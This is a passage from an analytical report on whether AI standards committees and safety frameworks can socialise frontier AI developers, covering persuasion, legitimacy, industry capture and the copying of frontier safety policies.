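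The directives define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Someone who keeps objecting has a right to be heard but no veto, and the committee's leaders decide whether her opposition is serious enough to need resolving. A delegate who gives way may have changed her mind, or she may have seen that the chair was about to record her objection and move on.

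### Persuasion and social influence

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished persuasion from social influence in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001). In persuasion, a participant adopts a new view because of the arguments she has heard, without coercion. In social influence, she keeps her old view but goes along with the group because its members reward agreement with praise and status and punish dissent with disapproval. Johnston thought that scholars who treat institutions as contracts had neglected both, partly because changes in what people want are hard to observe. Constructivists had put socialisation at the centre of their theories but had mostly not examined how it works.

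In the previous section's formula, persuasion raises *m*, the inner commitment, while social influence only raises *r*, the reputational reward. A delegate who has yielded to social influence will probably vote for the stricter text and defend it at the next plenary, since the same people will be there. At her own company, colleagues admire people who ship products quickly, so praise from an SC 42 working group matters much less.

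Persuasion is easier in a small group, where people can follow one another's reasoning and answer it. Social influence can grow with the size of the group, because more people are there to approve or disapprove. The plenary in Singapore brought together more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from IMDA and EnterpriseSG, the government agencies that hosted it. A delegate might feel some pressure to conform in a meeting that large, but she is unlikely to rethink her views on testing there.

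### Do AI committees offer good conditions for persuasion?

Johnston and others who study international institutions expect persuasion to happen mainly in small groups that meet repeatedly, work on a new problem, argue on technical grounds and attract little publicity. AI standards committees meet some of these conditions better than others.

Committee members do meet repeatedly. SC 42 holds a plenary twice a year, and its working groups continue in between. Some people also sit in both SC 42 and JTC 21, the European committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act (Hennessy and Mügge, *European standardization in flux*, 2026). But the groups are not always small. ISO and IEC recommend keeping working groups to a reasonable size but set no maximum. JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts and five working groups, so an even split would put more than 200 people in each. Far fewer probably attend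 an ordinary meeting, and fewer still may do the drafting.

Testing generative AI is new enough that many participants won't have settled views, and people new to a subject tend to be the easiest to persuade. But the newcomers are unlikely to be the engineers from frontier developers. An official who joined the mirror committee last year has more to learn about how large models fail than an engineer who has spent three years testing one for failures. The developers are therefore likely to persuade the other participants rather than be persuaded by them.

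The procedure rewards technical argument. In the later ballots, a vote against a draft counts only if technical comments accompany it. This helps an engineer with a sound objection, whichever country she comes from, but it helps less when the disagreement is about values. Hennessy and Mügge argue that deciding how much bias in an algorithm is acceptable lies beyond a standards body's technical expertise. The same is true of deciding how much danger a developer may accept before releasing a model. A committee can avoid such a dispute by agreeing on how to measure something and leaving others to decide how much of it is too much. The proposal for 42119-8 largely does this, since it describes how to assess a system but sets no numerical requirements.

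Privacy should also help persuasion, because people find it easier to abandon a position when nobody outside the committee will hear about it. Standards work on AI is private. Hennessy and Mügge interviewed ten people, and the insiders they consulted would speak freely only off the record. The privacy also makes it hard for scholars to find out whether anyone changed their mind.

A private meeting can still be highly political. Hennessy and Mügge say the European Commission joined working-group discussions in exceptional ways, especially on fundamental rights. Tatjana Evas is the lead lawyer representing the EU's AI Office in both JTC 21 and SC 42, according to AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025). American and Chinese officials also regard standards as part of the competition over AI. A delegate who thinks a concession would help a rival country, or make it more expensive for her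 employer to comply with European law, has reasons to resist even a good argument. JTC 21 therefore seems a worse setting for persuasion than a working group writing a voluntary specification.

Teaching around the Singapore plenary was more straightforward and was aimed at governments. ISO ran a workshop for standards bodies and policy makers from 15 countries. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) gave three days of training on how AI standardisation works, and its *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026) lists US diplomats among the speakers. The method resembled that of UNESCO's advisers. But the participants were again mostly officials, and even a well-trained delegate from a country without a frontier developer can influence such a developer only through the text she helps to write.

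### What happened in two earlier cases

Corinne Cath's ethnography of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a useful check on these expectations. The IETF writes many of the internet's basic protocols, and it seems well suited to persuasion because people take part as individuals, argue on technical grounds, and in many cases return year after year. It is much more open than SC 42, though, since anyone can read its mailing lists. Human-rights advocates joined in the hope that engineers would consider censorship, privacy and free expression when they designed protocols. They set up a research group in the IETF's sister organisation, and in 2017 the group published questions for engineers to ask about their designs.

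Cath found that the engineers' existing culture led them to resist the new norms. Many saw protocols as neutral tools and human rights as politics, which they didn't consider their job. The engineers were experienced, already shared strong ideas about good engineering, and had little reason to see the newly arrived advocates as authorities on it. Cath wrote the 2017 document with Niels ten Oever, so she had a stake in the campaign she was studying. Her involvement gave her access to meetings and conversations an outsider would have missed, but it may also have made the resistance stand out more to her.

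IETF engineers had accepted a related norm with much less trouble. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, the IETF declared pervasive monitoring a technical attack that protocol designers should try to counter. Engineers already defended protocols against attacks, so accepting the norm meant doing more of what they believed in. Delegates in AI committees may similarly accept that a new kind of failure should be tested for, because testing is a normal part of engineering.

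A more diverse group wrote ISO 26000, a guide to the social responsibility of organisations. Its working group met from 2005 to 2010 and grew to about 450 experts from 99 countries. ISO sorted them into six categories: industry, labour, consumers, government, non-governmental organisations, and a last one that included researchers. A mining company's delegate might spend a week revising a paragraph with a trade unionist and a consumer advocate, which she would rarely have had to do elsewhere.

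Scholars have treated ISO 26000 as a test of whether deliberation works across borders. In 2016, Rüdiger Hahn and Christian Weidtmann judged its development against ideals of deliberative democracy, such as including the people concerned and letting them argue on fair terms. Such research can show that participants listened to one another and revised the text, but it provides much less evidence about what the company delegates believed afterwards or whether their employers treated anyone differently.

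The agreement also required little of firms. ISO had decided before drafting began that the document would give guidance, not requirements, and that nobody would certify companies against it. In the earlier formula, *c* was close to zero for a firm that endorsed the text and did nothing more. Even so, five countries voted against the final draft, including the United States and India. Five years of discussion had not persuaded everyone to accept even a non-binding guide, although a national vote is a poor measure of what individual experts had come to think.

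### Who attends

A committee can persuade only the developers who take part, and in 2019 Cihon called the leading AI organisations "conspicuously absent" from standards work. Of those organisations, he found only Google and Microsoft on the American committee that mirrors SC 42. Some laboratories recognised that standards would matter but treated them as a task for later. OpenAI, for example, mentioned sharing standards research in its charter when describing a future in which it would publish less of its other work.

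Developers are now much closer to these committees. During the plenary week in Singapore, staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba discussed gaps in AI standards on a panel with the head of the Frontier Model Forum and an official from NIST. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026) lists the chair of SC 42 and the convenors of two of its working groups among the speakers before them. One convenor runs standards work at a Huawei research centre in Ireland, and the other leads Joint Working Group 2, which is responsible for 42119-8.

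The event is evidence of contact, but an hour on a panel involves far less contact than three years on a committee. It doesn't show whether anyone from these companies is a committee member or is helping to draft 42119-8. A year earlier, people who work on AI safety and people who write AI standards were still getting to know each other, and the organisers of a summit in London devoted part of its second day to closer collaboration between them.

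In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against the influence of corporate lobbying, published the fullest count of company members on a standards committee. It sorted 143 members of JTC 21 by employer and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies.

The 143 people are a small fraction of the more than 1,000 experts that Hennessy and Mügge report, so the two figures may cover different kinds of membership, or the committee may have grown. The count also groups consultancies with companies, though their interests differ. A consultant who sells compliance advice may want a demanding standard because her clients will need more help with it. Nor does the count measure influence, since one person who drafts the text every week has more influence than ten who read it before the ballot. Still, the count is evidence against seeing JTC 21 as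 a public-spirited body that teaches safety norms to a few companies.

### Who teaches whom

Critics go further and argue that companies influence the committee's views more than the reverse. Hennessy and Mügge report complaints from civil society that JTC 21's work lacks transparency and that large technology companies have co-opted it. A firm can gain this influence without bribery or threats. It can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, which a charity may be unable to afford. When the group needs a first draft, the engineer can supply one that describes what her company already does.

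This could happen even if everyone were sincere. When an expert explains why a stricter test would be unreliable, an official may well believe her, and the expert may be right. Persuasion has then worked as Johnston describes, but it has spread the developer's norms to the committee.

Defenders of developers' participation reply that nobody else has the necessary knowledge. Legislators delegate rules to standards bodies largely because companies and their engineers understand the technology better than officials do. A committee without developers might write tests that don't work on current models, and engineers would have good reason to ignore them. Excluding the companies would also end any chance of socialising their staff.

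The voting rules limit what any one firm can do. SC 42 had 51 participating members in late 2025. If all of them voted on 42119-8, Singapore would need 34 votes in favour, so 18 countries voting against could block it. A full International Standard is easier to block, because if only those 51 voted, 13 votes against would exceed a quarter. A company that had won over the mirror committees of five countries would still be well short of 13. Chairs and convenors must also set aside their national positions, and a chair has no vote.

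The same rules offer much less protection against an industry whose members agree. A committee may cap the number of experts that each country appoints, but several countries can still appoint employees of the same multinational. Its trade association can also apply for liaison status, which carries no vote but can include a place in the working group. And if most large developers opposed a requirement, a chair could hardly deny that they were an important part of the interests concerned. She could overrule them, but she would be more likely to look for wording they could accept.

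Capture and socialisation can happen in the same meeting, to different people and on different points. A developer might get its preferred definition of red teaming into the text while its delegate learns from a hospital's engineer that a model's mistakes look very different on a ward. The capture objection is strongest for norms that would cost developers a lot, since these give them the most reason to agree with one another and send their best people.

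### From the delegate to the training team

A delegate who has sincerely changed her mind still has to persuade her employer. Johnston's later book *Social States* (2008) suggests that this can happen. He found signs that Chinese diplomats who dealt with a regional security forum in Asia grew more favourable to multilateral security and argued for it inside their own government. Those diplomats worked in the ministry that handled the policy. At a large technology company, by contrast, standards work may belong to a separate department whose staff may seldom meet the people who train models.

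Persuasion works best on delegates whose employers leave them free to make up their own minds, but a company may give its delegates the most freedom on work it considers unimportant. If 42119-8 threatened to delay a release by three months, executives would take an interest and instruct their delegate. She would have more influence inside the company, because they would be listening to her, but less freedom to agree with anyone outside it.

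What a developer learns therefore depends on how it takes part. Cihon recommended that laboratories build capacity for standards work either in-house or through partnerships with outside organisations. Paying an outside organisation to follow the drafts and send in comments costs much less than several engineers' time, but the engineers then never hear the arguments. A laboratory that wanted to learn from the process would send the people who design its own tests, and would let them return to the same working group often enough for other members to challenge their views and sometimes win the argument.

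The best evidence of learning is probably in the committees' files. For a full International Standard, the committee's secretariat has to compile the comments on each draft and record how the committee dealt with them. Researchers who could match those comments to individual companies might find a developer that opposed a testing requirement in the first draft, accepted it in the third and then changed its tests before any customer asked it to. They would also need to see the company's internal records, because its delegate might have accepted the requirement only after learning that the company already met it.

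## Why a developer would treat a standards body as legitimate

Most people at an AI developer will never sit on a standards committee, so no committee will get the chance to persuade them to accept a norm. They may still follow its rules because of who wrote them, just as an electrician usually wires a house to the national standard without having read the reasons behind it. If AI engineers deferred to a standards body in this way, it could spread a safety norm through a company much faster than a single delegate could by persuading colleagues one at a time.

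A developer that sees a standards body as legitimate can adopt its norm before anyone at the company is convinced the norm is right, but deferring to the body is different from accepting the norm.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people support it because it is useful to them, and moral legitimacy when people judge that it does the right thing, whoever benefits. It has cognitive legitimacy when people find it easy to make sense of, or take it so much for granted that they hardly consider alternatives.

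Suppose a standards body recommends that developers let outsiders test their models before release. A company that grants the body pragmatic legitimacy follows the recommendation because customers in thirty countries recognise the body's name. A company that grants it moral legitimacy follows the recommendation because it thinks the body consulted the right people and had the public's interests in mind. If the body has cognitive legitimacy, the company's head of testing consults the standard when she plans a release because she takes for granted that this is part of the job.

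Pragmatic legitimacy is one of the outside rewards, *r* in the earlier formula, and disappears when they do. Moral legitimacy is the most promising for socialisation, since it already involves a view about what is right. Cognitive legitimacy is ambiguous, because the head of testing may be playing a role or may have absorbed the norm so completely that she no longer thinks about it.

Legitimacy is also collective, so a company can treat a standards body as authoritative while many of its staff privately doubt it. An engineer who thinks poorly of ISO may still cite its standards in a meeting because she assumes that everyone else respects them. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026) is part of a newer line of research on how individual and collective judgements combine.

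### ISO and IEC, the IEEE, and a body of the developers' own

The pragmatic case for ISO and IEC is about trade. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that national or regional technical requirements raise compliance costs and slow cross-border work. A developer that sells in many countries would rather meet one international standard than ten national ones, though it may still prefer none.

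ISO and IEC rely on their procedures for moral legitimacy. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write AI standards, people who use them and people at rival institutions. The experts thought that settled procedures had given the international bodies a generally strong reputation with governments and industry. One said the AI standards process was the most diverse they had ever joined. But interviewees also said that charities, small firms and poorer countries were underrepresented. One said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five.

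ISO's cognitive legitimacy is weakest among the companies that matter most here. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from standards work because they had no tradition of it. Internet companies had to learn how standards bodies operate because their products wouldn't connect without common protocols, whereas a chatbot works without an ISO standard. OpenAI's part in the Singapore panel suggests this has begun to change.

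The IEEE has an advantage with researchers because many already know it for publishing journals and organising conferences. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), it was also moving faster than ISO and IEC on some aspects of AI. One of its projects will set criteria for evaluating large language models. Fort objects that the IEEE isn't truly international because its participants are disproportionately American. This weakens its standing with developers in Brazil or India more than with those in San Francisco.

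The Frontier Model Forum, which the developers founded themselves, has strong pragmatic legitimacy with them. Its member companies know the models, and it can publish guidance without waiting for fifty countries to vote. Outsiders have less reason to grant it moral legitimacy, because the companies that bear the cost of a safeguard also decide whether the Forum recommends it.

Political scientists also distinguish between input and output legitimacy. Botzem and Dobusch (2012), in *Standardization Cycles*, take their definitions from the sociologist Renate Mayntz. A rule has input legitimacy if the people subject to it help devise it, and output legitimacy if it produces sensible results. On a literal reading, the Forum has more input legitimacy than ISO, because the companies that would follow its guidance write it. This definition leaves out people whom a badly tested model might harm, since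 they aren't subject to the rule. Botzem and Dobusch use a broader version that also counts the involvement of other interested parties, by which the Forum does worse.

### How legitimacy and adoption feed each other

Botzem and Dobusch describe standardisation as a cycle, drawing on the cases of Microsoft Windows and international accounting standards. Wide participation in writing a standard makes others more willing to adopt it. Adoption then brings benefits, such as easier coordination, and these benefits give output legitimacy to the standard, which attracts more adopters. When the standards body revises the standard, it starts from a stronger position and may need fewer participants.

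In the mid-1980s, at least five companies offered windowing systems for IBM-compatible computers. Microsoft announced Windows in November 1983 and released it two years later. It had first cooperated with IBM, then the leading computer maker, whose name lent credibility to Microsoft's products. IBM had also licensed Microsoft's earlier operating system, DOS, instead of buying it, which gave Microsoft a large base of users. Microsoft bundled Windows with DOS, and other firms wrote programs that ran only on Windows. Each new program made Windows more attractive to customers. Once Windows dominated, Microsoft no longer needed IBM and developed the standard alone.

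The accounting standards began with more participation and much less success. The organisation now called the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) started as a federation of national professional associations. Its early standards combined different and even conflicting national rules, and were too vague to satisfy either national law or investors. From the late 1980s it removed most of the options that didn't suit capital markets. It later cut its decision-making body from over 50 people to 14, and experts have dominated it since 2001. Most English-speaking countries had said they would enforce the standards only if the organisation became an independent expert body. The EU made the standards mandatory from 2005, and by 2012 more than 100 countries accepted them. After the financial crisis the European Parliament complained that the IASB lacked accountability, and a new supervisory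 body brought in regulators and international organisations.

Botzem and Dobusch conclude that output legitimacy partly replaced input legitimacy in both cases. But they deliberately chose standards that came to dominate their fields, so the comparison can't show how often a legitimate standard fails to spread. The accounting case also casts some doubt on the value of participation, because the standards spread only after the organisation had narrowed its membership and governments had backed it.

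They also count continued use as a source of legitimacy, though people can keep using a standard they resent. Berlin and Vienna delayed or abandoned plans to leave Windows because switching was difficult, which does not mean either city thought Microsoft was entitled to set the rules. The cycle therefore explains how a standard spreads better than it explains what adopters believe about it.

### Where the cycle can stall for AI

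Windows and the accounting rules helped their users coordinate, so each new adopter made them more useful to everyone else. A safety standard mostly lacks this effect. If a developer's rivals adopt it, that removes the competitive obstacle in the earlier formula but doesn't give the developer much reason to adopt it too.

Slow drafting can also leave a standard behind the technology. Roberts and Ziosi point out that much of the existing work on algorithmic bias assumes a system that sorts people into categories, such as applicants to interview or reject. A language model writes text for thousands of purposes, so counting the interviews each group received isn't enough to assess its bias. In 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, ISO and IEC published a specification on treating unwanted bias, but it doesn't specifically address language models. An engineer who finds that a standard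 covers only older technology may not consult the next one.

The text of a standard also has to be accessible. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that finished standards can cost hundreds of pounds and refer to other standards that add to the cost, while current drafts are usually not public. A large developer can afford this, but an academic or journalist who wants to check whether the developer has followed the standard may not be able to. A company also earns little public credit for meeting requirements that few people have read.

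Weak evidence about safeguards is harder to fix. Output legitimacy depends on visible results, but a safety standard works by preventing accidents, which is hard to observe. A developer that follows the standard for two years without a serious incident can't easily tell whether the standard helped or the model was never dangerous. According to Fort, NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards listed shared testing practices and incident response plans as urgent and ready for standardisation, but said that techniques for interpreting how models work needed more basic research. If a committee standardises a technique before researchers know whether it works, and engineers then find that it doesn't, they will trust the committee less.

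Developers can also choose among rival rule-makers. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports, the engineering consortium MLCommons publishes benchmarks, and government AI safety institutes publish guidance. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees felt overwhelmed by the options. Companies can turn their own practices into standards as well. Tech Policy Press' *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* compares this to social media platforms writing community standards and complaint procedures before most countries had laws on the subject.

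Having many standards bodies allows forum shopping, where a company picks the body with the most convenient rules. A body that gains a developer's support this way has only pragmatic legitimacy, and could lose it by making its rules stricter. But choice also provides useful evidence, because a developer that follows the more demanding of two standards when customers would accept either probably has its own reason to care about the difference.

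### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

A 2019 survey gives some idea of which institutions AI researchers were inclined to trust before chatbots made the technology famous. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of these, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019.

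Each respondent saw five organisations drawn at random from a longer list, and had to imagine each one in a position to shape advanced AI strongly. Respondents rated how far they trusted it to act in the public's best interests, from 0 for no trust at all to 3 for a great deal. The mean ratings include:

| Institution | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific associations | Above 2.0 | |
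| Intergovernmental research organisations | Above 2.0 | |
| European Union | 1.98 | |
| Partnership on AI (companies, academics and civil society) | 1.89 | |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |

OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored better than the other technology companies on the list, while Facebook scored worst of the American ones. Zhang and colleagues noted that the neutral scientific organisations with the highest ratings did relatively little to develop or manage AI.

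These results are mildly encouraging for standards bodies, particularly the IEEE, which resembles a scientific association. ISO is harder to classify because it is international and technical but isn't a research organisation. The survey measured trust in an organisation's intentions, and a researcher may trust a scientific association to mean well but still think its committee knows less than she does about testing a model.

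The response rate was also low, and researchers who care about governance may have been more likely to reply. The field has changed since the survey, too. OpenAI had stopped being a pure non-profit only six months earlier, and no government had yet set up an AI safety institute. The researchers had often chosen their employers, so they may have trusted those companies more than an outsider would. The figures are therefore not a reliable measure of what staff at frontier developers think in 2026.

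### What standards bodies can competently decide

A developer that doubts a standards body's competence has little reason to treat it as legitimate, even if it trusts the body's motives. Roberts and Ziosi used bias in language models as a test case because researchers had studied bias for years, but language models had made it harder to deal with. They concluded that international standards could clarify vague legal duties, help companies work under different national regimes and record good practice.

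Like Hennessy and Mügge, they doubted that technical bodies could settle questions of value such as fairness. American employers, for example, have a four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that using a standard based on that rule would be illegal in Britain. An ISO/IEC report on bias avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, without dealing directly with fairness.

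Roberts and Ziosi therefore want standards bodies to concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, well-established problems for which good practice already exists. Their standards would mainly cover management and procedure. Newer bodies would handle "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the latest models, and write detailed specifications that they could revise quickly. For example, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its model before release and record the results, while a consortium or safety institute would specify the current tests.

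Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. Newer organisations could replace the traditional bodies, as the IETF did when ISO tried and largely failed to write standards for the internet. But internet companies needed common protocols, while AI companies have weaker reasons to agree on strict safety rules without outside pressure. ISO and IEC could also use their fast-track procedures more often. They thought these would still be too slow, and that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

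Roberts and Ziosi don't claim that bias represents all of AI safety. The case for keeping detailed tests out of ISO seems stronger for dangers that are newer and less well studied than bias, such as models that act outside their developers' control.

The division of labour would also limit what standards bodies could teach. If ISO waits until a practice is well established, the leading developers will probably have learned it elsewhere and adopted it already. An ISO standard could still reach companies that lag behind, and over time it could lead people to take an agreed practice for granted.

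### Lessons from earlier private schemes

In 2022, Auld, Casovan and colleagues asked why companies and campaigners set up private rules. According to Carleton University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence Through Ethical Standards*, they drew their lessons from private sustainability schemes. They described three pathways by which companies and campaigners may use private rules: to oppose and fend off state regulation, to engage with states and push them towards particular rules, or to lead by example and inspire states to attempt something new.

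According to the paper, "engage and push" was the main pathway for AI ethics standards at the time. The Responsible AI Institute is an example, since it worked with the World Economic Forum on a certification programme while also taking part in ISO and IEEE work. The paper discloses that Casovan and Faveri, two of its four authors, worked at the institute, so they had a professional interest in private certification continuing.

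A developer's reasons for supporting a standards body affect how long the support lasts. A developer that mainly wants to keep regulators away may lose interest once the threat of regulation passes. Outsiders who suspect this motive will also be slower to trust the body, however carefully it consults them. Pushing for legislation gives the developer a longer-lasting reason to take part, though it may favour a law that suits its own interests.

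Auld and his colleagues thought the early standards might have an advantage, because later rules tend to build on earlier ones. They also expected more private schemes to appear, since demand for regulation might grow, a conspicuous AI failure might change what people wanted from standards, and particular industries and countries might write rules for their own circumstances. Three years later, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described confusion that fits this forecast. Such confusion also makes one early standard less likely to spread far enough to start the cycle that Botzem and Dobusch describe.

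### Openness, speed and the AI safety institutes

Supporters of the traditional process think its openness is worth the delay. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend voluntary consensus standards as the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, given that practical constraints rule out an ideal one, and they want an open process with many kinds of participants. But some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that wider participation had slowed the work. Newcomers who couldn't attend regularly would reopen questions the group had nearly agreed on, and one expert thought a new member needed more than 18 months to feel comfortable.

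A developer and an outsider may draw opposite conclusions about the same committee. If forty countries spend three years agreeing on a test, a charity may trust the result more because so many countries had a say, while an engineer at a frontier developer may trust it less because her team has already abandoned that test.

Fort proposes using AI safety institutes, which several governments began to set up in late 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan as technical organisations that had no regulatory powers and mainly tested advanced models. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers. Engineers could respect such an institute for its expertise, and outsiders could trust it more than a company because it answers to a government.

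Fort compared three groups that might write standards with the institutes' help:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU, which signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
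| The full membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements, and "legitimacy" in them mainly means acceptance by a broad range of countries and interested parties. An American developer might well defer more readily to a small expert group that Fort rates low than to the full membership of SC 42.

Under Fort's proposal, governments could use both groups. The smaller group could draft a standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42, where other countries could amend it and give it international standing. Institutes could also advise their national delegations or supply experts to the working groups, which might reduce the delegations' dependence on industry for technical knowledge.

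NIST has tried to both widen participation and save time through "zero drafts", preliminary texts it prepares with outside contributions before a formal committee starts work. Roberts and Ziosi suggest small, continuing grants for academics and participants from poorer countries. Some campaigners they interviewed doubted that commenting on drafts would give them real influence unless they could also take full part in the committee.

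The institutes have weaknesses of their own. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies and that their close relations with industry could compromise their impartiality. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with traditional standards bodies appeared weak. The institutes also depend on governments, which can change the institutes' priorities or budgets after an election.

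Dividing the work between an institute and ISO may not give a standard the legitimacy of both. Suppose ISO requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and an institute decides which tests count. Engineers may respect the tests, and outsiders may respect ISO's vote. But the tests determine how much a developer has to do, and the institute could weaken the tests without asking most of the countries that voted for the standard.

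## Copied policies, certificates and the gap between paper and practice

A developer can adopt a safety norm simply because its competitors have, without respecting the body that wrote it or hearing the arguments for it. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies for managing catastrophic risks, and the policies looked much alike. It is harder to find out whether a copied policy changes anything inside the company.

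### Why organisations grow alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same field become so similar, even when similarity doesn't make them more efficient. They called this process isomorphism and described three pressures that cause it. Coercive pressure comes from organisations that others depend on, such as a government or a large customer. Imitative pressure comes from uncertainty, since a manager who doesn't know what works can copy a company that seems successful. Professional pressure comes from shared training and careers, because people who studied the same subjects and move between the same employers take their ideas about good practice with them.

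Three developers can produce the same safety policy for different reasons. One writes it because a government asked for it. Another's lawyers don't know what such a policy should contain, so they adapt a competitor's. At the third, a newly hired head of safety rewrites the policy she helped draft in her last job. She is the most likely to bring convictions along with the text, though she too may bring only the template.

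John Meyer and Brian Rowan had already explained, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), how an organisation can adopt such a document and carry on as before. Outsiders expect a proper organisation to have certain departments, policies and procedures, and they reward it with money and trust for having them. But these may get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps them and shields its daily work from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It avoids close inspection, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

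A gap between policy and practice can arise without anyone being cynical. A safety team of five may write a careful policy that two thousand engineers never read. A policy that is ignored at first can also start to shape practice later, if new recruits take it seriously and complain when managers ignore it.

### From one policy to twelve

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties stronger safeguards to defined levels of model capability. For example, a developer may promise tighter security and better filters once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

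METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to produce frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only three of the sixteen already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks.

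Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025, when METR updated its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework.

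Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. It may well have done so, but some of the resemblance probably comes from a common source. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026. SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' frameworks, helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its own. Professional pressure works through people like these, who carry practices from one organisation to another.

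The nine companies that published after Seoul had also made a public promise to governments, which is a mild form of coercive pressure. The promise carried no penalty, and nearly a third of the signatories had not kept it ten months after the deadline.

METR's comparison shows which elements the twelve frameworks share. (Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model.)

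| Element | Companies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
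| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Six of the twelve companies had all nine elements in their policies: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere had four, while Naver and NVIDIA had five each. Every company promised some oversight and a way to update the policy, neither of which constrains a company much. Fewer promised to halt development, or to test in a way that avoids underestimating what a model can do. This is roughly what we would expect if companies most readily copied the parts that demand least of them, although all twelve also promised safeguards on deployed models, which cost money.

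Some departures from the common pattern were deliberate. Cohere declined to cover nuclear risks and self-replicating models because it considered the research on them methodologically immature. Even if that judgement is wrong, giving a reason for the omission shows that Cohere had thought about what it was copying.

### Scoring the promises

Two frameworks can have the same headings but commit their companies to very different things. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher scored most of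 the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. Microsoft scored 18 per cent, although it had all nine of METR's elements. A company that took the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could have copied much more from the others.

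The gap was widest on governance, where the best available provisions would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. Eight of the twelve frameworks didn't provide for an executive risk officer, and seven didn't involve internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on established precedents from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still developing. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy others when they were unsure what to do. On governance, developers knew of well-tried arrangements but mostly left them out, perhaps because an independent risk officer could delay a chief executive's plans.

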